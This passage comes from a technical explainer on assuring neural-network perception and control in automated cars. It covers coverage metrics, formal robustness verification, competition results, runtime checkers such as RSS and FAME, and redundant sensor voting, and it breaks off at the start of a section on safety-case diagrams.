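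neuron coverage = (number of neurons with output > t for some x in T) / (number of all neurons)

If a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, neuron coverage is 62.5 percent. For most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100 percent of the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons. Neuron coverage can therefore differ between a test set of one image and a test set of a thousand, while code coverage is often 100 percent for both.

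Their tool also generates tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an image x that all of them assign to the same class c. It then changes the image in small steps to increase

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁·Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂·fₙ(x).

Here Fⱼ(x)[c] is the score for class c from the network that the tool is trying to make disagree with the others, the sum runs over the other networks, and fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the goals. The tool checks whether the networks disagree, so no one has to label each new image. To keep the images realistic, the tool is limited to changes such as brightening or darkening the whole image or adding small black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens.

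DeepXplore (2017) searches for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. On average it found one failure per second on a laptop. One steering network correctly turned left, but turned right into a guardrail when the same image was slightly darker. The method can't find errors that all the networks share, for instance because none was trained on images of wheelchairs.

These failures are real, but they aren't evidence that coverage helped to find them, and later studies suggest that it helps little. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended an earlier comparison, using four datasets and nine networks. The coverage-driven test generator found fewer failures than gradient-based attacks, which change the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. Yang and colleagues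 then separated the generated tests that had raised coverage from those that had not, retrained networks on each group, and found no significant difference in the networks' quality. This second result is more damaging to the case for coverage, because tests that reach new parts of a network's behaviour should be more useful for training. They also cite an experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues in which rewarding an attack for coverage made it worse at finding failures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives a similar result in its title.

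These studies, however, mostly judge a network by how it handles deliberately manipulated images, which is a narrow measure of quality. Yang and colleagues also found that retraining a network on the failures exposed by one method did not fix those exposed by the other, so the coverage-driven tests were at least finding different problems.

Researchers have also proposed finer measures. One divides the range of each neuron's output into k sections and requires the tests to reach all of them. With k = 1,000, a steering network of 1,560 neurons has 1.56 million sections to cover. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) includes a version of modified condition/decision coverage, which ISO 26262 highly recommends at ASIL D. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes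 a version in which the tests must show that a change of sign in one neuron can by itself change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. However, a neuron's sign usually has no meaning that a reviewer can trace to a requirement, unlike a condition in hand-written code such as "the brake is pressed".

### Covering the road conditions

Engineers can measure how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the tests cover. They describe the ODD by attributes such as road type, weather and light, each divided into a few values. Six attributes with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, probably too many to stage on a test track. A common compromise is pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from different attributes, such as low sun and a wet road, to occur together in at least one test. A well-chosen set of 25 tests achieves this for all six attributes.

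Reviewers can easily understand gaps in this kind of coverage. For example, if no test combines low sun with a wheelchair user, they can see why that matters and ask for one. However, the 25 tests include at most 500 of the 2,500 possible combinations of three values, so low sun, a wet road and a wheelchair user may never appear together in a test. The tests also cannot cover an attribute that nobody listed. One successful test in moderate fog is weak evidence about slightly thicker fog, because a network's output can change abruptly between two conditions that look similar to a person.

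### What a robustness proof claims

Formal verification can close such gaps, provided that somebody can describe the conditions mathematically. The most studied property is local robustness. Let x be an image, written as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, and let ε be a small number. The network is robust at x if it gives the same answer for x′ as for x, for every x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

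With ε = 1/255, each value may go up or down by one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so this condition allows up to 3³⁰⁷² different pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. That is too many to check one by one, even with an exhaustive search like the one NASA ran on small models of Toyota's throttle software, so verification tools calculate with ranges of values instead.

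Consider a toy network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.6

The network reports a pedestrian if its output y is positive. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, y is 1.1, so the network reports one. Does it still report one if each input can be anywhere between 0 and 1 (ε = 0.5)?

The simplest method is interval arithmetic. The sum 2x₁ − x₂ is smallest at 0 − 1 = −1 and largest at 2 − 0 = 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. Similarly, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y is then 0 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so the proof fails.

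The network is robust on this whole range, and the true minimum of y is 0.6. A value of −0.4 would need h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at the same time, but h₂ reaches 1 only at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where h₁ is 2. Interval arithmetic is loose because it treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. The interval always contains every possible output but may be wider than necessary, so a failed proof does not mean that the network fails.

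Branch-and-bound tightens the result by cutting the input range into pieces and calculating the bounds for each piece separately.

| Range of inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 2.6 | No |
| x₁ up to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.6 | Yes |
| x₁ from 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 2.6 | No, so split again |
| x₁ from 0.5, x₂ up to 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 2.6 | Yes |
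| x₁ from 0.5, x₂ from 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 2.1 | Yes |

The three pieces on which the proof succeeded cover the whole range, so the proof is complete. Splitting the input range is practical with two inputs but infeasible with 3,072, so for images the tools usually split on the ReLU units instead. In one branch the unit's sum is negative and its output is zero, while in the other the unit passes its sum on unchanged. With n undecided units there can be up to 2ⁿ branches.

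Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Linear bound propagation encloses each unit between two straight lines, so that the bounds still contain x₁ and x₂. For the toy network, h₁ is at least (2x₁ − x₂)/2, and h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Substituting both gives

y ≥ (2x₁ − x₂)/2 − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + 0.6 = x₁/2 + 0.1.

The x₂ terms cancel, and y is at least 0.1 without any splitting. The bound on h₁ used a factor of one half, but any factor from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. Factors of 0 and 1 both give the earlier lower bound of −0.4 on y. Several of the best current tools search for good factors automatically.

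### From aircraft advisories to 138 million weights

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could prove properties of networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. It was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Checking every combination of active and inactive units in one network would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that Reluplex postpones splitting a unit into cases for as long as it can. Even so, some of the original proofs took days and others never finished.

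Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. For each problem, a tool must prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report 13 tools and 30 sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds.

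In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 percent. Nearly a third of the problems concern text classifiers with about 4,000 weights, and it solved 91 percent of the rest. The networks have between a few hundred and 138 million weights. The table shows the winner's results on ACAS Xu, on the largest network, and on the problems closest to driving.

| Network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
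|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Generated camera images of a vehicle ahead | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove properties about it. Some of the problems for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change. The traffic sign classifiers have less than a fiftieth as many weights, but nobody proved any properties about them. Their weights are restricted to +1 and −1 to save computing power, and the allowed changes go up to 15 brightness steps. Two of the three classifiers recognise more than 95 percent of the German signs in their test set, but test accuracy shows little about robustness.

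The object detector did much better, but it is a cut-down version of a real one. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its developers trained it on manipulated images to make it more robust. Training for provable robustness also tends to reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one of the competition's networks classified 84 percent correctly, and the winning tool could prove 66 percent robust to changes of two brightness steps. For a version trained to withstand eight steps, the figures were 57 and 35 percent.

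The software that produces the proofs can be wrong. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 incorrect answers in the main track, and the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while the winner managed 123. That could be a real advance or a bug, and the scores don't show which, because the problems' designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples. On cruise control, the winner solved all 50 problems and found 16 counterexamples, but two other tools found 17, so they must have refuted something that the winner claimed to prove. This is probably due to rounding, since the rules accept a counterexample that misses the limit by up to 0.0001 but don't count it against a tool that claims a proof.

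The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers want to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. For a safety case, such proofs would be much better than trusting the tool.

### Small pixel changes and pedestrians

Local robustness only requires a network's answer to stay the same under small changes to an image, so somebody still has to check that the answer for each original image is right. A tool could prove that a detector is robust at every image in a test set even if the detector always reported an empty road, because its answer would never change.

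The proof also covers only images that are almost identical to the originals. If a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a light wall and moves sideways by one pixel, the values along the edge of the coat may change by 150 brightness steps. The new image looks the same to a person but is far outside the range of the proof. One of the competition's benchmarks calculates how an indoor scene changes when the camera moves, which is much closer to what happens on a road. But its movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

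Increasing ε does not solve this. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) that a range large enough to contain a night-time version of an image also contains pictures that no camera could produce. A network can get some of these pictures wrong without being dangerous, so the proof fails for irrelevant reasons.

Engineers would like to prove that the detector reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one. A verification tool would need a mathematical formula over pixels that defines this set of images. Nobody has one, as Salay and Czarnecki found when they tried to specify a pedestrian. With such a formula, a conventional program could detect pedestrians and the network would be unnecessary.

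Another approach uses a neural network to generate the images. In the competition problems about a vehicle ahead, this generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a camera image, and another network estimates the distance from that image. A proof then covers all distances and variations within the given limits, but only for images the generator can produce. Nobody has proved that those images include all the vehicles a car will meet.

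### Fog with a single dial

Ghalan and colleagues found a way to describe fog, night and low sun without a formula for each. They worked in the driving simulator CARLA, where they could capture the same view in clear conditions and in, say, fog. Their set contains every blend of the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

The verification tool then handles one unknown number per image instead of thousands. The number's range was divided into 16 parts, and linear bound propagation was applied to each.

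They applied this to four small end-to-end networks, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units, that steer a car at a constant 20 mph on a simulated highway and a simulated city road. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres on each side. They calculated a tolerable steering error of 0.012 of the maximum angle, or about 0.8 degrees, from this margin, the speed, the wheelbase and an assumed 1.85 seconds before an error is corrected. A network passes if fog can't shift its steering, averaged over the route, by more than this limit. Papers in this field call such a network "certified", but the word has no regulatory meaning, as Ghalan and colleagues note.

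On the highway, the proof and the simulated driving gave matching results in all six cases that involved fog, night or low sun. This match is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had chosen the 1.85 seconds by looking at when cars left the lane on that same highway, though the proof results also hold for a range of other values. They used the same value for the city road, where the results matched in four of six cases. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane, but the proof tool showed that fog or darkness could push the steering over the limit if its strength varied along the road in the worst possible way. Real fog is patchy, but it is unlikely to form a pattern that pushes the steering the same way at all 133 points checked.

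On the city road, the network trained only on clear images had an average steering error of 69 percent of the limit in full-strength fog and 37 percent in full-strength low sun. At intermediate strengths the error exceeded the limit, which testing only at full strength would have missed. Ghalan and colleagues use this to explain why the car left its lane in both conditions. The explanation seems incomplete, since the car drove at full strength, where the error was within the limit. Perhaps the limit was too generous, because it assumes a car in the middle of its lane, and this network already strayed by 0.42 of the available 0.67 metres on a clear day.

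The blends also only approximate fog. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a half-and-half mixture of a clear and a foggy image differs from a photograph taken in thinner fog. Still, they are much closer to what a driver would call fog than a range of independent pixel changes is. DeepCert, the tool in the stop-sign example below, follows a similar idea. Such work remains rare for complete driving networks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that formal verification of these networks is much less developed than benchmark testing.

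### Controllers with a few inputs

Proofs are more useful for a learned component that receives a few physical quantities instead of an image. Suppose a network controls the brakes and has two inputs, the speed v in metres per second and the distance d in metres to a stationary obstacle. The brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/16 metres to stop. If the network makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, engineers can require that

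for every v from 0 to 40 and every d up to v²/16 + 0.3v, the network requests full braking.

At 20 metres per second, the network must brake once the obstacle is within 31 metres. This requirement covers every distance up to 31 metres, and each of its terms has a physical meaning. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes networks of this type as relatively straightforward to verify because they usually have a few simple layers.

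*Vancomycert* (2026), a study of a drug delivery system, stresses that tools which verify a network in isolation cannot establish that a control system stays safe over time. In the braking example, proving that the car stops requires a further short argument about its motion. At the last decision before the network had to brake, the obstacle was more than v²/16 + 0.3v metres away. At constant speed, the car travels at most 0.3v metres before the brakes respond, which leaves more than the v²/16 metres it needs to stop. *Vancomycert* cites VerSAILLE, a systematic method for extending proofs about a network to the whole control system. Engineers first prove that any controller obeying certain rules is safe indefinitely, and then verify that the network obeys them. Its developers demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance.

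However, the proof takes the distance d as given. If a camera network misses the obstacle, the controller receives the wrong input and can satisfy its specification while the car drives on. The proof also does not help when a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. For a car with learned perception and a learned controller, verification can therefore remove almost all doubt about the controller but leave the larger doubt about perception.

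### How far simulated images can stand in for real ones

Developers can prove little about perception, so they rely heavily on tests, many of them in simulation. A simulator can place a child behind a parked car a thousand times without endangering anyone. The results are evidence about real roads only if the network responds to simulated images much as it would to real ones.

Checking whether images look alike can mislead, because a network may react differently to similar images. Before using the CARLA simulator's own fog, Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard physical formula for fog. The formula reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, explaining 85 percent of the variation in the road area, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They abandoned the formula, but the simulator's fog could differ from real fog in the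 same way, and they did not test their networks on real roads.

A better check compares the network's behaviour on matched pairs of images. Engineers photograph a scene on a test track, rebuild it in the simulator and run the detector on both versions. Suppose that, in 1,000 scenes, the detector misses a pedestrian in 20 of the real images and 20 of the simulated ones. The miss rates agree, but if only five scenes are missed in both versions, the simulation has predicted a quarter of the real misses. It might still be good enough for estimating the overall miss rate, but not for identifying which situations are dangerous.

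Good pairs are hard to obtain. Ghalan and colleagues considered a public collection that matches real photographs in bad weather with clear views of the same places. The two photographs in each pair come from separate drives, so the camera position and the scene differ as well as the weather. Even two sets of real photographs can differ enough to lower a classifier's accuracy. In the competition, the best traffic sign classifier recognised 96 percent of German signs but only 88 percent of Belgian and 82 percent of Chinese ones, counting only sign types that also occur in the German set.

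Comparing matched real and simulated images supports the simulator's accuracy only for conditions like those in the pairs. Developers most need simulation for rare and dangerous situations, for which they have the fewest real images to compare.

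## Surrounding a neural network with checks, 2017 to 2026

Engineers who can't prove that a perception network works can still limit the effect of its mistakes on the car by assuring a simpler part that checks the network's results and intervenes. ISO 26262 can accommodate this through ASIL decomposition, which lets a sufficiently independent part take on a whole ASIL D requirement. But the simpler part has to recognise a dangerous command without the network's help, which is easy for an engine throttle but hard when the danger depends on what is in a street scene.

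### Three levels of throttle monitoring

Carmakers already had a working example in E-Gas, a throttle-monitoring scheme similar to the fix Barr proposed for the Camry. Großmann, Hirz and Fabian report in *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (2016) that a working group of the German car industry association standardised E-Gas and that drive-by-wire systems have used it since the 1990s.

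Level 1 is the ordinary engine software, which turns the pedal position into torque. Level 2 checks the result with a much shorter calculation. If the driver presses the pedal a fifth of the way down, for example, level 2 might calculate that the engine should deliver at most 60 newton metres. If the engine is delivering 200, level 2 intervenes, whether the cause is a flipped bit or a programming error. Level 3 uses a separate chip to check the processor itself, with the kind of question-and-answer test that Becker and colleagues also describe.

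The blog post *EGAS Architecture Concept* lists the guidelines behind the scheme. Monitoring functions must be simple. A defect counts as "assumed" until it has lasted for a certain time, so that a brief disturbance doesn't disable the car. The system reacts in stages and may stop the engine only if no milder reaction keeps the car controllable. It must also test its shutoff paths in every driving cycle.

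Texas Instruments (2023) considers E-Gas usable beyond engines if it suits the new application's diagnosis and timing needs. However, E-Gas doesn't transfer easily to perception. Its Level 2 can be short because a formula gives the permissible torque from a single number, the pedal position. There is no comparable formula for calculating from a camera image how hard a car should brake.

### A checker for the planned path

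Designers of automated cars therefore often put the check later, on the planned trajectory. A "doer", which may contain any number of networks, proposes a trajectory, and a "checker" tests it against fixed rules. If the trajectory fails, a "fallback" takes over and typically brings the car to a stop. The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, in which a complex, high-performance controller runs alongside a simple, highly assured one. *Savvy* (2024) points out that the logic for switching between the two is complex because it has to trade safety against performance. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) adapts Simplex to driving but relaxes its "closed world assumption", roughly that the designers know in advance what the controller will encounter.

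The best-known rules for such a checker are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver assistance supplier Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted rules under which a car never causes an accident. They accepted that no car can avoid every accident, since others can always drive into it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as more about breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions than about how to drive.

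One of these conditions is a minimum distance to the car ahead:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to respond before it brakes, and might accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

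Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

When the gap shrinks below 40.4 metres, the rear car has half a second to react and must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the distance is safe again. If it does, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula keeps it positive in both cases. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this argument by induction to a whole journey, so a car that always responds this way never hits the one ahead.

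The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max. An infinite b_max would remove the assumption, but the minimum distance in the example would grow to 65 metres because the rear car would treat everything ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values because these determine both safety and traffic flow.

Road conditions also change the required distance. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 metres per second squared while the front car is on dry asphalt, the required distance is 96 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that using one worst-case distance for all roads would produce a car that nobody wants to use. It proposes dividing the ODD into small regions with strict limits and proving each one safe. The car must then determine which region it is in, and recognising ice from a distance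 is another perception problem.

### Separate perception for the checker

Every quantity about the front car in the RSS formula comes from perception. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian and the checker uses the network's list of objects, a path that hits the pedestrian satisfies every rule. In *The Safety Shell*, Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) compared several designs that differ in where the checker gets its information.

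| Source of the checker's information | Errors it can catch | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The same perception as the planner | Planning errors | Perception errors go unnoticed |
| One separate, usually simpler perception system | Planning and perception errors, unless both systems make the same one | A false detection can stop the car |
| The same, plus a direct comparison of the two systems | Also disagreements that are not yet dangerous | Harmless differences can stop the car |
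| Two separate perception systems | More of the perception errors | Limited options for a fallback |

Using a separate system to check the network seems to lead back to the original problem. If the checker has to find pedestrians as reliably as the network should, it needs perception at least as good as the network's, and someone has to assure that perception too.

The usual reply is that the checker has an easier task, because it only has to detect whether something solid is in the way, without telling a pedestrian from a post. This reply fits the Tempe crash fairly well. The software never settled on a class for the woman, but it placed her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, which would have left the car roughly the distance it needed to stop. The reply is weaker for a pedestrian who is still on the kerb. Braking for everything beside the road would make the car useless,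 so the checker has to predict who will step out, and identifying the object helps a lot with that prediction.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a voter compares the outputs of several different learned perception models and excludes any model that deviates too much from the others. If this isn't enough, the car switches to a perception path that uses no AI. This path is easier to analyse, but it has to be good enough to drive on, at least until the car has stopped.

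### Three sensors and a vote

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified design and illustrative numbers to explain the safety concept of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In this design, a comfort channel normally drives the car. For redundancy, three further channels, one each for camera, radar and lidar, track the objects ahead and check whether the car keeps a safe distance. If at least two of them request emergency braking, the car brakes.

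The benefit of this vote is easy to calculate if the channels fail independently. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians the three channels miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Werling and colleagues add a small allowance for the limited data and estimate miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vote fails if any two channels miss the same pedestrian, which has a probability of about

(1·2 + 1·3 + 2·3) / 1002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

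Engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the complete car, a hundred times as many as when they test the channels separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also rely on independent sensing subsystems. They aim for one fatality per billion hours and think about 100,000 hours of recorded driving can support the claim that a system meets this target.

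The results of these calculations depend heavily on the assumption that the channels fail independently. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 encounters, something about the scene hides the pedestrian from two channels at once. The vote then fails about ten times as often as calculated, and a test of 1,000 encounters has a 90 percent chance of including no such scene.

Werling and colleagues give stationary objects as an example of such scenes, since both radar and lidar software sometimes fail to distinguish them from the background. The channels in their example are also all neural networks, so they could share a weakness caused by their training data. If nobody included overturned trailers in that data, all three networks can overlook the same trailer. Only the distance check, the voter and the switch to emergency braking are simple enough to be treated as error-free.

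To make it less likely that channels fail together, the design calls for sensors based on different physical principles, an independently collected training dataset for each channel, and error checks on the shared training tools. These steps may not remove all dependence between channels, so Werling and colleagues also try to measure what remains. Engineers list conditions that might affect a channel, such as rain or how far an obstacle intrudes into the lane, and vary them systematically on a test track. They keep even a weak influence in the model if it affects several channels. A Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that depend on one another, then includes these shared influences in the estimate of overall risk.

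This is much better than multiplying the three miss rates, but it only covers influences that somebody thought to list. Separately collected datasets can also have the same gap, especially if the test drivers used the same kinds of roads.

Disagreement between channels is useful even without a vote, though Hanselaar and colleagues point out that it doesn't show which channel is wrong. If every channel misses the same object, there is no disagreement to detect.

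### Detecting unfamiliar images

Another kind of check, an out-of-distribution detector, estimates whether an input image resembles the training data, so that the car can slow down or hand over control before it relies on the network in unfamiliar conditions. One simple version uses the network's confidence, which tends to be lower on unfamiliar images. Another trains a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct images. The reconstruction should be poor for images unlike its training data. SMIRK, a research system for pedestrian braking discussed in the next section, includes an input check of this kind.

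Either version produces a score, and engineers have to choose a threshold. A stricter threshold lets fewer dangerous images through but causes more false alarms on harmless ones. At ten images per second, a detector that wrongly rejects one image in a thousand raises 36 false alarms an hour, so the false-alarm rate has to be very low. Engineers can borrow the E-Gas idea of an assumed defect and react only if the alarm persists for, say, half a second. A car at 50 km/h travels another 7 metres in that time. In the example of the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the delay would use up more than a third of the 1.3 seconds available.

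A more basic problem is that unfamiliar inputs aren't always the ones a network gets wrong. A network may correctly detect a pedestrian in a bright yellow costume that appears nowhere in its training data, and miss one in a grey coat on an ordinary street. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise an alarm for the first pedestrian but probably not for the second, who is the one in danger. The detector's miss rate also depends on which images the testers count as unfamiliar, so a rate measured on images of snow doesn't apply to images of overturned trailers.

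Counting errors is not simple for checks that intervene while the car is driving. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* treats each decision to allow or intervene as a yes-or-no answer and compares it with the right decision. But a successful intervention can prevent the accident that would have shown it was necessary. Some researchers therefore record simulated drives without the check and then replay them with it.

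### When stopping is dangerous

False alarms matter more because stopping is not always safe. In a checker design with a simple fallback, a ghost object (a detection of something that isn't there) can make the car brake hard for no reason, and the checker has then made the car more dangerous. Even a justified stop can leave passengers in a dangerous place. Hanselaar and colleagues note that being stopped in the fast lane of a highway is not a safe state.

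Suppose the network makes a potentially fatal mistake once in 10,000 hours, and the checker catches it but also stops the car needlessly once in 100 hours. The checker then makes 100 needless stops for every useful one. It improves safety only if fewer than one in 100 needless stops leads to a comparable crash. Uber's one-second suppression of braking was meant to avoid such stops.

Designers limit unnecessary braking in several ways. BMW's two-out-of-three vote prevents a false detection in a single channel from triggering the brakes, and the safety concept treats unnecessary hard braking as a hazard with its own requirement. The restriction to slow motorway traffic presumably helps too, since the cars behind are also slow. Another design lets the planner use only the space that both perception systems classify as free. The car then plans around most falsely detected objects from the start,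 so the checker needs to intervene less often.

The fallback can also do more than make an emergency stop. It usually aims to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped on the road shoulder. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a main difficulty is computing a backup trajectory during the drive that is both verified as safe and physically possible for the car. The car also needs working perception to reach the shoulder.

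The Safety Shell of Hanselaar and colleagues gives the car several complete driving channels that check each other's plans. The car can switch to a different channel and try to continue the journey instead of stopping. In the designers' own simulations, the design was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available more of the time. However, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* cautions that the logic for handing over between redundant systems can itself fail, and that research on safety algorithms tends to neglect this.

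Some conditions both cause a failure and weaken the fallback meant to handle it. Werling and colleagues describe a car that detects a steering problem and tries to brake to a stop. If a slippery road caused the steering problem, the brakes won't work well either.

### FAME and its path to ISO 26262

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) claim more directly than most that a runtime monitor can lead to compliance. Their Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME) turns a written safety requirement into a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measurements may change over time. A tool then uses the formula to generate a small program that checks the network's inputs and outputs as the car drives. If the network breaks the rule, this monitor can trigger an emergency stop, switch to a backup or reduce the car's speed. Engineers also use the recorded violations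 to retrain the network and refine the rules.

The demonstration used YOLOv4, an object detection network, in the CARLA driving simulator. The rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of images while it remained there. The monitor used less than 0.1 percent as much computing time as the network.

| Simulated runs | Failures of the detector | Caught by the monitor | False alarms |
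|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary | "99% reliability" | Not given | 0 |
| 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians | 31 | 29 | Not given |

In one of the failures, the car turned into low sun and the network stopped detecting a clearly visible pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The monitor raised the alarm because it had been tracking the pedestrian before the turn. This is a strength of the approach, since the network's output gave no sign of the failure.

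The monitor caught 29 of the 31 failures, or 93.5 percent, which is weak evidence about how many dangerous situations it would catch. Yang and Wang counted a failure when the network's output broke the rule, and the monitor checks the same rule, so a correctly programmed monitor should catch nearly all of them. In another of the failures, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian on the pavement, and the network's confidence dropped for three images without losing the pedestrian entirely, which broke the rule but may not have endangered anyone.

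With only 31 failures, the true miss rate could also be as high as 21 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate in ordinary runs could be up to 3.6 percent, which would mean up to about two false alarms an hour if a run lasts a minute. A monitor like this is most likely to raise false alarms in bad weather, but there is no figure for the false-alarm rate in those conditions.

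In both failures that the monitor missed, the network had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule against classifying a true pedestrian as a statue. Checking that rule requires information about which objects are true pedestrians, which is available in the simulator but not in a car on the road. The same limitation applies to anyone the network never classifies as a pedestrian, as happened in Tempe.

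Their route to ISO 26262 compliance is ASIL decomposition. A network responsible for an ASIL D function would work alongside a monitor developed to, for example, ASIL B and a verified mechanism for reaching a safe state. But the ASILs of the network and the monitor have to add up to D. If the monitor is at B, the network also needs to meet B, and the standard's software methods don't work well enough on a network to show that it does. The safe-state mechanism can't make up the difference, because it acts only when the monitor triggers it.

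Raising the monitor to ASIL D would make the ASILs add up, but it wouldn't make the monitor independent. Werling and colleagues read the standard as allowing decomposition only if each part meets the original safety requirement by itself. They concluded that their own three sensor channels don't qualify, since each sometimes misses objects, and kept the original ASIL for every channel even though the channels vote. FAME's monitor is further from qualifying than BMW's channels because it has no perception of its own, so it can't make the car brake for a pedestrian the network didn't report.

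The evidence supports the claim that FAME detects, with little overhead, when a network's output becomes unstable or a tracked pedestrian vanishes. This detection could be a useful part of a safety case. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that FAME makes a network acceptable for an ASIL D function, and Yang and Wang acknowledge that their results come from one network and one type of rule in a simulator.

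## The first full assurance arguments for learned components, 2021 to 2025

Tests, proofs and runtime monitors produce evidence about a network, but someone still has to explain why that evidence shows that a car is acceptably safe. In conventional software, the chain from hazard to requirement to test provides much of this explanation. Developers have to rebuild much of that chain for a network. Researchers at the University of York published a method for doing this in 2021, and a Swedish group used it in 2022 to produce and publish a complete safety case for a pedestrian detector. Everything in that case is public, so outsiders can check whether the evidence supports the claims.

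### An argument drawn as a diagram

Both groups use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which boxes linked by arrows represent the parts of an argument. Suppose engineers want to argue that a braking system's pedestrian detector is good enough. A small part of their diagram, written out in words, might contain the following:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
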